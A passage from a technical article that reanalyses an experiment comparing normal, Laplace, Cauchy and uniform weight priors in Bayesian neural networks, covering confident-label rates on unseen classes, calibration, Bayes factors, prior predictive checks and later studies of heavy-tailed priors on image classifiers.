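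Ranking the priors separately on known and unseen classes gives different orders:

| Dataset | True positive rate, best to worst | False positive rate on unseen classes, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Wine | Uniform, Cauchy, normal and Laplace (tied) | Uniform and Laplace (tied), normal, Cauchy |
| Influenza | Normal, Laplace, Cauchy, uniform | Laplace, Cauchy, uniform, normal |
| Synthetic | Normal, uniform, Laplace, Cauchy | Cauchy, Laplace, normal, uniform |
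| MNIST | Uniform, Cauchy, Laplace, normal | Normal, Cauchy, Laplace, uniform |

Comparing each pair of the four priors on each of the four datasets gives 24 comparisons. In 15 of them, the prior with more true positives also had more false positives on unseen classes. In seven, one prior was better on both rates. In the other two, both on the wine dataset, the priors tied on one rate.

A partial explanation for this pattern is that if a prior makes a network more confident about everything, more of its correct labels pass the threshold, and so do more of its labels for unseen classes. D'Angelo and Henning argue more generally that there can be a trade-off between good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

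On both influenza and MNIST, the prior with the highest true positive rate was the worst prior for unseen classes. Among 1,000 influenza viruses of known subtypes, the network with the normal prior would give two more correct confident labels than the network with the Laplace prior. Among 1,000 viruses of unseen subtypes, however, it would give a confident label to 40, and the Laplace network to fewer than one. The Laplace network is therefore the better choice here for finding new subtypes.

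Choosing the prior by accuracy would have worked better on MNIST, where the normal prior was both the most accurate and the best on unseen digits. On the synthetic data, the same method would have picked the normal prior again, although it ranked third on unseen classes.

### Better on both rates, or a trade-off

On the synthetic data, the normal prior had a slightly higher true positive rate than the uniform prior (0.600 against 0.598) and a lower false positive rate (0.152 against 0.228). The network with the uniform prior also made more than twice as many confident errors on known classes. At this threshold, the normal prior is therefore the better choice of the two, however the different mistakes are weighted.

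The same two priors present a trade-off on MNIST. The uniform prior's true positive rate was 4.5 percentage points higher than the normal prior's, and its false positive rate was 5.1 points higher. If 100 of every 1,000 images showed unseen digits, the uniform prior would give about 40 more correct confident labels and about seven more wrong ones. That could be worthwhile for sorting letters, but not for reading drug doses.

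However, a user can also trade one rate for the other by moving the threshold. To find out whether a prior helps a network separate known classes from unseen ones, we would have to compare the networks at the same false positive rate or compare their AUROCs. Silvestro and Andermann did not report AUROCs, but they did report both rates under a second criterion, a Bayes factor above 150, which was stricter than the 0.95 threshold on MNIST and slightly looser on the synthetic data.

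| MNIST prior | True positive rate at 0.95 | False positive rate at 0.95 | True positive rate, stricter criterion | False positive rate, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.535 | 0.098 | 0.462 | 0.068 |
| Normal | 0.490 | 0.047 | 0.394 | 0.025 |
| Laplace | 0.499 | 0.061 | 0.403 | 0.034 |
| Cauchy | 0.501 | 0.057 | 0.406 | 0.032 |

Under the stricter criterion, the uniform prior had fewer true positives and more false positives than the normal prior did at 0.95. So the uniform prior's higher true positive rate on MNIST probably came from greater confidence overall, and a normal-prior network with a lower threshold would probably have done better. Linear interpolation between the two criteria gives a similar result for the heavy-tailed priors. At a false positive rate of 0.047, the true positive rate would be about 0.46 for the Cauchy and 0.45 for the Laplace, compared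 with 0.49 for the normal.

The Cauchy prior's first place on the synthetic data also looks less impressive after this adjustment. Under the looser criterion, its true positive rate was 0.582 and its false positive rate was 0.147, close to the normal prior's 0.600 and 0.152 at the 0.95 threshold. A slight linear extrapolation to the normal prior's false positive rate gives the Cauchy prior a true positive rate of about 0.59. The Cauchy prior had fewer false positives at 0.95 mainly because fewer of its predictions reached that threshold.

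Changing the threshold would not fix the normal prior's performance on influenza. Even under the stricter criterion, it accepted 1.9% of viruses from unseen subtypes, while the Laplace prior accepted fewer than 0.1% under either criterion with almost the same true positive rate. This is the best evidence in the experiment that a heavy-tailed prior can separate known from unseen classes better than N(0, 1).

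These comparisons are approximate. A Bayes factor depends on each class's probability under the prior as well, so it may rank some inputs differently from the predictive probability. The published rates are also averages over different choices of classes.

### How often a confident prediction is right

The published rates are enough to check calibration above the threshold. Every prediction there has a confidence of at least 0.95, so at least 95% of them should be correct if the network is well calibrated. The rates are not enough to calculate ECE, which requires the confidence of every prediction.

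If the true positives and the confident errors are both shares of all known-class inputs, the share of confident predictions that are right is

$$\frac{\text{true positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate} + \text{confident error rate}}.$$

For the normal prior on the synthetic data, this is $0.600/(0.600 + 0.010)$, or 98.4%. The last column repeats the calculation for a test set where half the inputs come from unseen classes, so that those false positives count as errors too.

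| Synthetic data | Confident predictions that are right, known classes only | Confident predictions that are right, half of inputs unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 96.5% | 70.5% |
| Normal | 98.4% | 78.7% |
| Laplace | 98.5% | 78.6% |
| Cauchy | 98.3% | 79.8% |
| Dropout | 91.8% | 49.8% |

All four BNNs pass the check on known classes. Their average confidence above the threshold could be anywhere between 0.95 and 1, so we cannot tell whether they were slightly overconfident or underconfident. The dropout network was overconfident by at least three percentage points, if we treat the share of forward passes that predict a class as the network's confidence in that class.

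On MNIST, at least 99% of confident predictions about known digits were right under every prior, compared with 79% for dropout. The uniform prior again had the lowest share among the priors, at 99.4%.

Good calibration on known classes did little to prevent confident errors when half of the inputs came from unseen classes. Even the best BNN was wrong in one out of five confident predictions. With the normal prior, more than 95% of confident predictions are correct only while unseen classes make up less than about 12% of the inputs. With the uniform prior, the limit is about 4%, because the network makes more errors on known classes and its errors increase faster as the share of unseen classes grows.

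The normal, Laplace and Cauchy priors have nearly identical results in this table. On the synthetic data, avoiding the uniform prior mattered much more than choosing among the other three.

### The dropout comparison

On every dataset, the gap between dropout and the worst BNN was larger than the gap between the best and worst priors. On influenza, dropout accepted 33.2% of viruses from unseen subtypes, compared with 4.0% for the normal prior and almost none for the Laplace prior. On the synthetic data, it accepted 62.6% of samples from unseen classes, compared with 22.8% for the uniform prior. Dropout also had the highest true positive rate on the synthetic data, 0.681, so part of the difference reflects a general tendency towards high confidence. On MNIST, it had a lower true positive rate and a higher false positive rate than every BNN.

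This supports the use of BNNs, but the dropout baseline was weak. The dropout rate was 0.2 on influenza, 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on the synthetic data. At a rate of 0.01, a layer of 20 nodes loses no nodes in $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, of passes. Most passes are therefore nearly identical and give the same label, even for an input on which samples from the full posterior would give different labels.

The measure of confidence may have further disadvantaged dropout. If each pass votes only for its top class, a hundred passes that all give "3" a probability of 0.6 produce a vote share of 100%. Averaging their probabilities, as a BNN does, would give 0.6, well below the threshold. A fairer comparison would average the dropout probabilities as well.

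On MNIST, dropout also reduced accuracy from the ordinary network's 88.2% to 75.7%. Some loss is understandable in a network with so few nodes, but a drop this large suggests that a better-tuned baseline would have done better. Silvestro and Andermann reported only accuracy for the ordinary networks, so their table does not show how a threshold on an ordinary network's confidence would have compared.

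### How strong is the evidence?

The wine results rest on very few errors. The false positive rates correspond to whole numbers of bottles out of 48, and exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% intervals for them overlap almost completely:

| Prior | Unseen wines accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 of 48 | 4.2% | 0.5% to 14.3% |
| Laplace | 2 of 48 | 4.2% | 0.5% to 14.3% |
| Normal | 3 of 48 | 6.3% | 1.3% to 17.2% |
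| Cauchy | 4 of 48 | 8.3% | 2.3% to 20.0% |

All the networks were tested on the same 48 wines, so any two can also be compared using only the wines on which they disagree. McNemar's exact test, which does this, gives a p-value of at least 0.5 for the uniform and Cauchy priors, whichever wines they accepted. Dropout accepted 15 wines and the Cauchy prior accepted four. The p-value for this pair is at most 0.02, its value if they accepted none of the same wines. The wine data therefore support a difference between dropout and the BNNs but not a ranking of the priors. Under the stricter criterion, all four priors rejected all 48 wines.

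Another weakness of the known-class results on wine is that they probably describe the networks' own training data. True positive rates of 0.954 and 0.985 match 124 and 128 wines out of 130. Under the stricter criterion, the rates of 0.877, 0.785, 0.823 and 0.769 match 114, 102, 107 and 100 out of 130. No smaller number of wines could produce all six values after rounding, and the two varieties used in training have 130 wines in total. So there was no separate test set, unless Silvestro and Andermann used cross-validation, which tests each network on wines left out of its training. The false positive rates do not have this problem, because no network trained on the third variety.

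The results on the other datasets are more reliable because the experiments were repeated ten times. Silvestro and Andermann plotted the range of results over these repeats, but that range reflects both the effect of the prior and the difficulty of each choice of classes. For example, the test is harder for a network trained on 4 but not on 9 than for one trained on both. Reporting the difference between two priors for each choice of classes would remove much of this variation.

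#### The informedness column

Silvestro and Andermann ranked known-class performance by informedness, normally defined as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Here the false positives are the confident errors on known classes. The values printed for the four priors fit this definition on the wine and influenza datasets but not on the other two.

| Prior | Synthetic, printed | Synthetic, recalculated | MNIST, printed | MNIST, recalculated |
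|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.591 | 0.576 | 0.769 | 0.532 |
| Normal | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.736 | about 0.490 |
| Laplace | 0.550 | 0.566 | 0.753 | 0.498 |
| Cauchy | 0.534 | 0.554 | 0.752 | 0.500 |

The printed MNIST values cannot be right under this definition because they exceed the true positive rates. On the synthetic data, the values for the uniform and normal priors look swapped, although this would not explain the other two discrepancies. After recalculation, the normal prior replaces the uniform as the best for known classes on the synthetic data. The false positive rates on unseen classes do not change because the formula does not use them.

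#### Shape or spread?

The four priors differ in spread as well as shape, and some of the results follow the order of their standard deviations closely:

| Prior | Standard deviation | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, MNIST | True positive rate, MNIST | False positive rate on unseen digits, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.490 | 0.047 |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 0.890 | 0.924 | 0.499 | 0.061 |
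| Cauchy, cut off at 5 | 1.62 | 0.883 | 0.923 | 0.501 | 0.057 |
| Uniform | 2.89 | 0.863 | 0.914 | 0.535 | 0.098 |

On both datasets, accuracy fell as the prior's standard deviation rose. On MNIST, the true positive rate rose with the standard deviation, as did the false positive rate, with one exception. We would expect this if spread mattered more than shape, because larger weights permit more extreme confidence. Silvestro and Andermann tested only one scale for each shape. If spread did matter more, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.89 might have performed much like the uniform prior, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 might have beaten all four.

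Spread does not explain the influenza results, where the narrowest prior, N(0, 1), had the most false positives. The other priors may have done better because of their heavy tails or flat tops, or N(0, 1) may have been too narrow for these data. Testing a wider normal prior would have shown whether the difference came from shape or width.

Some differences in the results could also come from how well the sampler worked with each prior. If a first layer of 20 nodes reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it has 15,680 weights, and a random walk explores so many dimensions slowly. Silvestro and Andermann had already truncated the Cauchy prior to help the sampler converge.

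### Related tests and later use

*The effect of prior assumptions over the weights in BayesPI* (2010) added Laplace and Cauchy priors to a Bayesian network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. The choice of prior strongly affected the amount of computation but had only a minor effect on the quality of the predictions. This is compatible with the 2020 results, in which accuracy varied by at most 3.2 percentage points between priors. The BayesPI study did not test unseen classes, where the relative differences between priors were largest in the 2020 experiment.

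No later study appears to have repeated the four-prior comparison, although *npBNN*, the Python library behind the 2020 paper, is public. The library includes a parallel sampler that runs several linked chains. *Bayesian deep learning model finds clues about the evolution of open habitats* (Öjefors Stark, 2022) describes a package from the same researchers that works for any classification or regression task.

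Silvestro and Andermann returned to the normal prior in their next major application, *The origin and evolution of open habitats in North America* (Andermann, Strömberg and colleagues, 2022). They used a BNN with an N(0, 1) prior on every weight to reconstruct where the continent had open vegetation, such as grassland, and where it had forest over the past 30 million years. They compared 20 configurations with different layers, inputs and training data, but did not compare priors.

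They also replaced the fixed threshold of 0.95 with one chosen from the data. For the best network, a threshold of 0.63 was enough to raise accuracy from 88.7% to above 90%, and the network still labelled 92% of the test sites. It marked the rest "unknown", which in this study means that it could not decide between open and closed vegetation, not that it had found a third type. The results therefore cannot confirm that the BNN detects new classes.

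Three of the 20 configurations did provide a test on unfamiliar inputs, because Andermann and colleagues trained these networks only on present-day vegetation. The networks classified 89 to 91% of present-day sites correctly but only 51 to 60% of fossil sites, where always predicting "closed" would have scored 54%. No probability threshold raised their accuracy on the fossil sites to 90%. This suggests that the networks were often confident when wrong, even though the classes were the same and only the inputs had changed. Because the networks all used the same prior, we can't tell whether another would have helped.

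Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, ran the closest later test of BNNs against ordinary networks. They trained on 500 to 5,000 MNIST digits and used clothing, other handwritten scripts and printed letters as OOD inputs. Their BNN used variational inference with 500 samples per prediction. Its prior was a mixture of two normals, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, which has heavier tails than a single normal. The prior's overall standard deviation is only 0.26, about a quarter that of N(0, 1).

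The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four OOD datasets, with the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the uncertainty score for both networks.

| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, BNN | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 |

With 500 images, the ordinary network did worse than chance, mainly because it was more confident about characters from other alphabets than about digits. The BNN's advantage shrank with more data, but at 5,000 images its AUROC was still 0.16 higher, even though the two networks had almost the same accuracy. This agrees with the advantage over dropout in the 2020 experiment. However, clothing and printed letters differ from digits more obviously than one digit differs from another, and the networks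 had seen all ten digits in training.

Raina and Schmah also suggest that the prior affects how well mutual information, which measures disagreement between posterior samples, detects OOD inputs. On MNIST with 5,000 images and the mixture prior, its average AUROC was 0.95, almost the same as entropy's. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a normal prior, it was only 0.69, against 0.91 for entropy. They attribute the difference to the more flexible mixture prior. But the CIFAR-10 experiment also used different images and a larger network, and it centred the prior on weights pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. Any of these changes could have made the posterior samples agree more. Comparing the two priors on the same images with the same network would have tested the explanation directly.

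## What the priors predict before training

It is hard to judge from the density of a single weight what a prior does to a whole network. A prior predictive check shows this before training, by examining the prior predictive distribution: the predictions a network makes when its weights come from the prior alone. The check has three steps:

1. Draw a complete set of weights from the prior.
2. Run the inputs through this network and record the class probabilities for each one.
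3. Repeat with many new draws.

Averaging predictions for one input over draws from the prior gives the prior probability of each class for that input. Averaging over inputs for one draw shows how a single network divides the data among the classes. Suppose half the draws label every photograph "cat" and the other half label every photograph "dog". The average over draws is 50% for each class, which looks like reasonable uncertainty, but the average over inputs shows that each network puts every photograph in the same class.

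### How the weight scale multiplies through the layers

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden nodes, three classes and no biases. Its hidden nodes are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The output layer gives each class $c$ a score $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

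Both inputs equal 1. A draw from N(0, 1) gives the first hidden node weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second node weights of 1.3 and −0.8, so the hidden values are 1.0 and 0.5. The output weights are 1.1 and −0.2 for "cat", 0.3 and 0.4 for "dog", and −0.7 and 0.4 for "toad". The scores are therefore 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5.

A normal prior with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies every weight in this draw by $\sigma$. The hidden values then grow by a factor of $\sigma$ and the scores by $\sigma^2$:

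| Prior standard deviation | Scores | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.125, −0.125 | 0.39, 0.34, 0.27 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 |
| 2 | 4, 2, −2 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.002 |
| 3 | 9, 4.5, −4.5 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.000001 |

At a scale of 3, the softmax is saturated, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The classes rank in the same order in every row, so in this network the scale changes the confidence but not the predicted label.

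Each further layer contributes another factor of $\sigma$. For a ReLU network without biases, whose weights are independent and symmetric around zero, the variance of a score over prior draws is

$$\text{Var}(z) = \lVert x\rVert^2\,\sigma_1^2 \prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \frac{d_l\,\sigma_{l+1}^2}{2},$$

where $L$ is the number of weight layers, $\sigma_l$ is the prior standard deviation in layer $l$ and $d_l$ is the number of nodes in hidden layer $l$. The 2 appears because a ReLU removes half of the average squared value. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derived the full distribution for normal weights. It also depends on the layer variances only through their product, so doubling the scale in one layer and halving it in another makes no difference to the scores.

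The variance formula applies to all four priors in the 2020 experiment, whatever their shape. The networks in that experiment had two hidden layers and therefore three layers of weights, so the standard deviation of the scores grows with $\sigma^3$. The last column uses hidden layers of 20 and 5 nodes, as in the influenza networks, and an input vector of length 1.

| Prior | Standard deviation of a weight | Cubed | Standard deviation of a score |
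|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Cauchy, cut off at 5 | 1.62 | 4.3 | 21 |
| Uniform | 2.89 | 24 | 120 |

With two classes, a logit lead of 3 gives a probability of 95%. All four priors therefore favour confident networks, the uniform prior extremely so. This is consistent with the uniform prior's high rates of confident errors on the synthetic data and MNIST, although training also changes the weights.

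Designers can prevent the scores from growing with layer width by giving the weights in wider layers a smaller prior variance. Arnstad and colleagues note that normal priors usually have a standard deviation inversely proportional to the square root of the layer width. In a rule by Kaiming He and colleagues, the variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, which makes every factor in the product above equal to 1. Silvestro and Andermann instead used an N(0, 1) prior for every layer, regardless of width.

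### Heavier tails in deeper layers

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018) proved in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* that node values have heavier tails in deeper layers, even when every weight has a normal prior.

A node in the first hidden layer sums fixed inputs multiplied by normal weights, so its value before the ReLU is normal. A node in the second layer multiplies its normal weights by first-layer values, which are random. Given those values, the sum is normal with a variance that depends on them. The second-layer node's prior before the ReLU is therefore a scale mixture of normals, a family that includes the Laplace and Cauchy distributions. Each further layer mixes the variances again.

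For a node value $U$ in hidden layer $\ell$, the theorem gives

$$P(|U| \ge u) \le \exp\left(-u^{2/\ell}/K\right)$$

for some constant $K$, and no larger exponent than $2/\ell$ would be correct. To see the effect, suppose that the tail follows this formula exactly and that a value beyond some point $u$ has a probability of 1%:

| Hidden layer | Exponent of $u$ | Probability of a value beyond $2u$ |
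|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.000001% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.15% |

Vladimirova and colleagues also express this as a penalty on node values. A normal prior on the weights acts roughly like a squared penalty on node values in the first layer and like the lasso's absolute-value penalty in the second. As with the lasso, the penalty describes only the posterior mode. The theorem covers ReLUs and similar activation functions that grow without limit. Functions such as tanh keep node values between fixed bounds, which rules out heavy tails.

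Width works in the opposite direction. Noci and colleagues showed that wider layers bring the scores closer to a normal distribution. One measure of this is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a zero-mean variable divided by its squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution. For the scores of a ReLU network with normal weights and no biases, it is

$$3\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{5}{d_l}\right).$$

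This is 7.5 for hidden layers of 20 and 5 nodes, 12 for the two layers of 5 nodes in the MNIST networks, and 3.03 for two layers of 1,000 nodes. Extreme scores are therefore a larger concern in the small networks of the 2020 experiment than in wide networks with the same variance.

*Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021) extends the theorem to other weight priors. With Laplace weights, the exponents in the first three layers are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, half as large as with normal weights. The uniform and truncated Cauchy priors exclude weights beyond 5, so they also limit every score for a given input. Yet the uniform prior produces the widest spread of scores among the four priors, so a prior without tails can still saturate the softmax.

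### Why one network favours one class

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, applied a prior predictive check to ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier. They repeatedly drew its weights from N(0, 1) and ran all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through each resulting network. Each network gave most of the probability to the same few classes for every image. The favoured classes changed between draws, so the average over 100 draws was close to even across classes. They concluded that N(0, 1) is a poor prior, because the functions it typically produces hardly distinguish between images.

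Changing the prior's scale did not solve the problem in these tests. Using He's rule for the weights gave a similar result, even with all biases kept close to zero. In a smaller network with five inputs and three classes, an N(0, 1) prior put all the outputs in one class. A standard deviation of 0.05 made the labels more varied, but they depended little on the input.

*Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) explains how this can happen even without biases and with classes that have identical distributions. A ReLU's output is never negative, so its average over the data is positive. Each class's score combines these averages using different random weights, which gives the class an offset that is the same for all inputs. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) states that one class dominates when these offsets differ between classes much more than the scores vary between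 inputs. With tanh, positive and negative node values tend to cancel, so the offsets are small.

Francazi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, using an untrained network with two convolutional layers. With tanh and average pooling, the most common outcome was an even split between the labels. With ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, most draws gave nearly all photographs the same label.

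Before training, deeper networks tend to put more of their inputs in a single class. In an idealised model with two classes, random inputs and very wide ReLU layers, half of all networks drawn from the prior put at least 68% of inputs in one class when there is one hidden layer. That figure rises to about 75% with two hidden layers and 96% with ten.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, disagreed that the check shows a serious fault in normal priors. They reproduced the one-class draws with a prior variance of 10 and attributed them to a scale so wide that the softmax saturates. With smaller scales, single draws spread probability reasonably evenly over the classes. They also trained with the wide prior on 10, 100 and 1,000 images and found that the posterior samples quickly lost their strong preference for one class.

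The two sides partly measure different things. In the two-layer example, a smaller scale made the probabilities more even but left "cat" the most probable class. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant also cannot change the most probable class in any other ReLU network without biases. A narrower prior therefore prevents overconfident draws, but it does not make the networks better at telling inputs apart. That depends more on the architecture and data preprocessing.

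*Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) compared the confidence of networks drawn from the prior with confidence after training. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the scale of a normal prior completely determined the average confidence of prior draws but had almost no effect on confidence after training. The ordinary posterior had low confidence at every scale. A cold posterior, which sharpens the distribution over weights, could reach 99% confidence even when the confidence of prior draws was close to the minimum of 10%.

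This is good evidence that a prior predictive check does not forecast confidence on familiar images. It is weaker evidence about unseen classes, where the prior may matter more.

The average prediction of several confident networks can be unconfident, as with the kettle photograph. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) reports CIFAR-10 test images for which the probability of the true label switched between nearly 1 and nearly 0 across successive HMC samples.

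### Unequal class probabilities in the influenza networks

Silvestro and Andermann ran their own check on one of the ten influenza training sets. They used the same random-walk sampler as in training but ignored the likelihood, so it sampled weights from the prior. They then averaged the resulting predictions for each of 500 viruses. Under all four priors, the five subtypes had unequal probabilities, which were consistent across the viruses. Silvestro and Andermann attributed the imbalance to how the features interact with the architecture and the weight prior.

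However, symmetry rules out such an imbalance in the exact prior average. The output weights of every class had the same prior, so swapping the weights of two classes gives an equally probable network with those two class probabilities reversed. Averaged over all possible draws, each of the five subtypes must therefore have a probability of exactly 0.20 for every virus, whatever the features or the number of layers.

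The imbalance most likely arose because the sampler produced too few independent draws. The ResNet-20 experiment showed that one network can favour the same classes for all inputs, so all inputs share the sampling error, which would explain why the imbalance was so consistent across viruses. If each draw put every virus in a single subtype, an estimate from 20 independent draws would have a standard error of 0.09, and an estimated probability of 0.05 would not be surprising. With 5,000 independent draws, the standard error would be below 0.006. A random walk takes small steps, so thousands of successive samples may be no more informative than a few independent ones.

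A random number generator can draw independent weights directly from any of the four distributions, so sampling the prior does not require a random walk. A prior-only run is still a useful test of the sampler because the correct answer is known to be 0.20. A large imbalance is a sign that the sampler may not have explored the posterior well either.

### Bayes factors and their equivalent thresholds

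Silvestro and Andermann used the estimated class probabilities to calculate Bayes factors, their alternative to a fixed confidence threshold. The Bayes factor for class $k$ is its posterior odds divided by its prior odds:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{P(k \mid D)}{1 - P(k \mid D)} \bigg/ \frac{P(k)}{1 - P(k)}$$

Here $P(k \mid D)$ is the predictive probability of the class for one input after training, and $P(k)$ is its probability for the same input before training. In their example, a class has a predictive probability of 0.93, or odds of 13.3. A prior probability of 0.20 (odds of 0.25) gives a Bayes factor of 53, while a prior probability of 0.05 (odds of 0.053) gives 252. Only the second value passes their threshold of 150, which statisticians commonly treat as very strong evidence.

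With $K$ equally probable classes, the prior odds are $1/(K-1)$. A Bayes factor of 150 then corresponds to a predictive probability of

$$p = \frac{150}{150 + K - 1}.$$

This is 0.993 for two classes, 0.974 for five and 0.943 for ten. The criterion is therefore stricter than the 0.95 threshold for two or five classes and slightly looser for ten. The false positive rates on unseen classes moved accordingly:

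| Dataset | Training classes | Equivalent threshold | Uniform prior: at 0.95, then BF > 150 | Normal prior: at 0.95, then BF > 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 2 | 0.993 | 0.042, 0 | 0.063, 0 |
| Influenza | 5 | 0.974 | 0.014, 0.005 | 0.040, 0.019 |
| MNIST | 5 | 0.974 | 0.098, 0.068 | 0.047, 0.025 |
| Synthetic | 10 | 0.943 | 0.228, 0.243 | 0.152, 0.164 |

The rates for the Laplace and Cauchy priors moved in the same directions, except that the Laplace prior's influenza rate was below 0.001 under both criteria. The true positive rates followed the same pattern under every prior. For example, the uniform prior's true positive rate on the synthetic data rose from 0.598 to 0.613.

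Silvestro and Andermann suggest that Bayes factors may account better for uneven class probabilities. But the lower false positive rates on three datasets are not evidence of this, because the number of classes explains the direction of every change, and a higher probability threshold would also have lowered the rates.

When the class probabilities are equal, the Bayes factor always rises with the predictive probability. Both rank a given network's predictions in the same order, so using the Bayes factor cannot improve AUROC. Errors in the estimated prior probabilities can make the order worse. With a Bayes factor threshold of 150, the network accepts a label at a predictive probability of 0.888 if the subtype's estimated prior probability is 0.05, but only at 0.990 if the estimate is 0.40. If the true prior probability is 0.20 for both subtypes, the network accepts labels too easily for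 the subtype estimated at 0.05 and rejects correct labels for the one estimated at 0.40.

A Bayes factor is more useful when the prior favours some classes. This could happen if a designer centres the prior on weights from earlier training, or gives the output weights of different classes different priors. The Bayes factor then measures how much the training data changed the odds, excluding the prior's preference. Removing that preference makes sense if it is an accident of the weight prior. If it reflects real knowledge, such as the rarity of a virus subtype, the predictive probability already includes that knowledge and is the better guide to whether the label is correct.

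A fixed Bayes factor is a poor threshold for rejecting unfamiliar inputs when there are many classes. With 1,000 equally probable classes, raising one class's predictive probability to 0.13 multiplies its odds by about 150, which is a Bayes factor of 150, but the network still assigns an 87% probability to that label being wrong.

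## Heavy-tailed and normal priors on image classifiers

The four-prior experiment used very small networks and only one scale for each prior. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) compared priors on larger image classifiers and repeated the main tests with wider and narrower priors. Heavy-tailed priors made fully connected networks more accurate but mostly did not help convolutional ones. In fully connected networks, their effect on calibration and OOD detection varied with the dataset.

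### What trained weights look like

Fortuin and colleagues looked for a better prior by examining the weights that ordinary training produces. They trained networks using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with no penalty on the weights, which corresponds to a uniform prior. If training regularly produced weights that are very unlikely under a normal prior, that would be a reason to try a different prior.

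The fully connected network had 100 nodes in each hidden layer, and every node took input from all the nodes in the layer before. The convolutional network applied each of its filters, a 3 × 3 grid of weights, at every position in the image. After training on MNIST, both networks had more extreme weights than a normal distribution would give. A Laplace distribution fitted the tails reasonably well.

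A Student-t distribution was fitted to the weights of each layer in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The degrees of freedom were low near the input, which means heavy tails, and much higher in later layers, where the weights were close to normal. This may be because early filters respond to a small part of the image, so they need a few large weights and many near zero.

Neighbouring weights in a convolutional filter also tended to have similar values. In the small convolutional network, distant weights in the same filter were negatively correlated in the first layer and uncorrelated in the second. In ResNet-20, weights were spatially correlated in every layer, and more strongly in later layers.

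These patterns are only indirect evidence about which prior to use. A histogram pools all the weights in a layer, and a mixture of normal distributions with different variances has heavy tails, so normal priors with several scales might fit equally well. SGD can also produce heavy tails by itself. Arnstad and colleagues ask whether a prior should reinforce the heavy tails of trained weights or counteract them.

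### The priors and the sampler

Fortuin and colleagues compared an independent normal prior with a Laplace prior and a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom. For convolutional networks they added a correlated normal prior. For positions $j$ and $j'$ in the same filter, a distance $d(j,j')$ apart in pixels, its covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(w_j, w_{j'}) = \sigma^2 e^{-d(j,j')}.$$

In a 3 × 3 filter, adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37 and weights at opposite corners have a correlation of 0.06. Each weight on its own still has a normal prior, but smooth filters become more probable. For adjacent weights, $(\sigma, \sigma)$ has 2.3 times the prior density of $(\sigma, -\sigma)$, whereas the two densities are equal under an independent normal prior.

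The prior variances followed He's rule. In a fully connected network for MNIST, this gives a standard deviation of 0.05 in the first layer, which has 784 inputs, and 0.14 in layers with 100 inputs.

Fortuin and colleagues used stochastic-gradient sampling in cycles of 45 passes through the training data. In each cycle, the steps started large, which helped the sampler reach new regions, and then shrank towards zero. The sampler added noise only in the last 15 passes and saved the weights after each of the last five. A chain of 60 cycles produced 300 samples, and they discarded the first 50. They ran five chains for each combination of network, dataset, prior and temperature, and the main experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours.

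To check convergence, they calculated $\hat{R}$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It should be close to 1, with a common upper limit of 1.01. $\hat{R}$ for the loss was at most 1.009 in the small networks under every prior, but between 1.05 and 1.13 in ResNet-20, so the results for the small networks are more reliable.

They also took good convergence under the correlated prior as a sign that it suits images. Convergence was good for ResNet-20 without data augmentation, where the correlated prior had the lowest $\hat{R}$ for the loss, but with augmentation its value of 1.066 was the highest of the four priors.

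### Rotated digits and pictures of clothes

For networks trained on MNIST, Fortuin and colleagues measured error and NLL on the ordinary test digits but calibration on rotated ones. Rotated digits still belong to known classes but are harder to recognise, so a calibrated network should become less confident as its accuracy falls. This is a harder test than ECE on ordinary test images, and a prior that does well on one could do badly on the other.

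The test for OOD detection was whether the network was more uncertain about FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothes, than about digits. This is an easier test than the one in the 2020 experiment, where the unseen classes were other digits.

### Results by architecture

This table compares the heavy-tailed priors with the normal ones, including the correlated normal prior where the network is convolutional.

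| Network and training data | Error and NLL | Calibration | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
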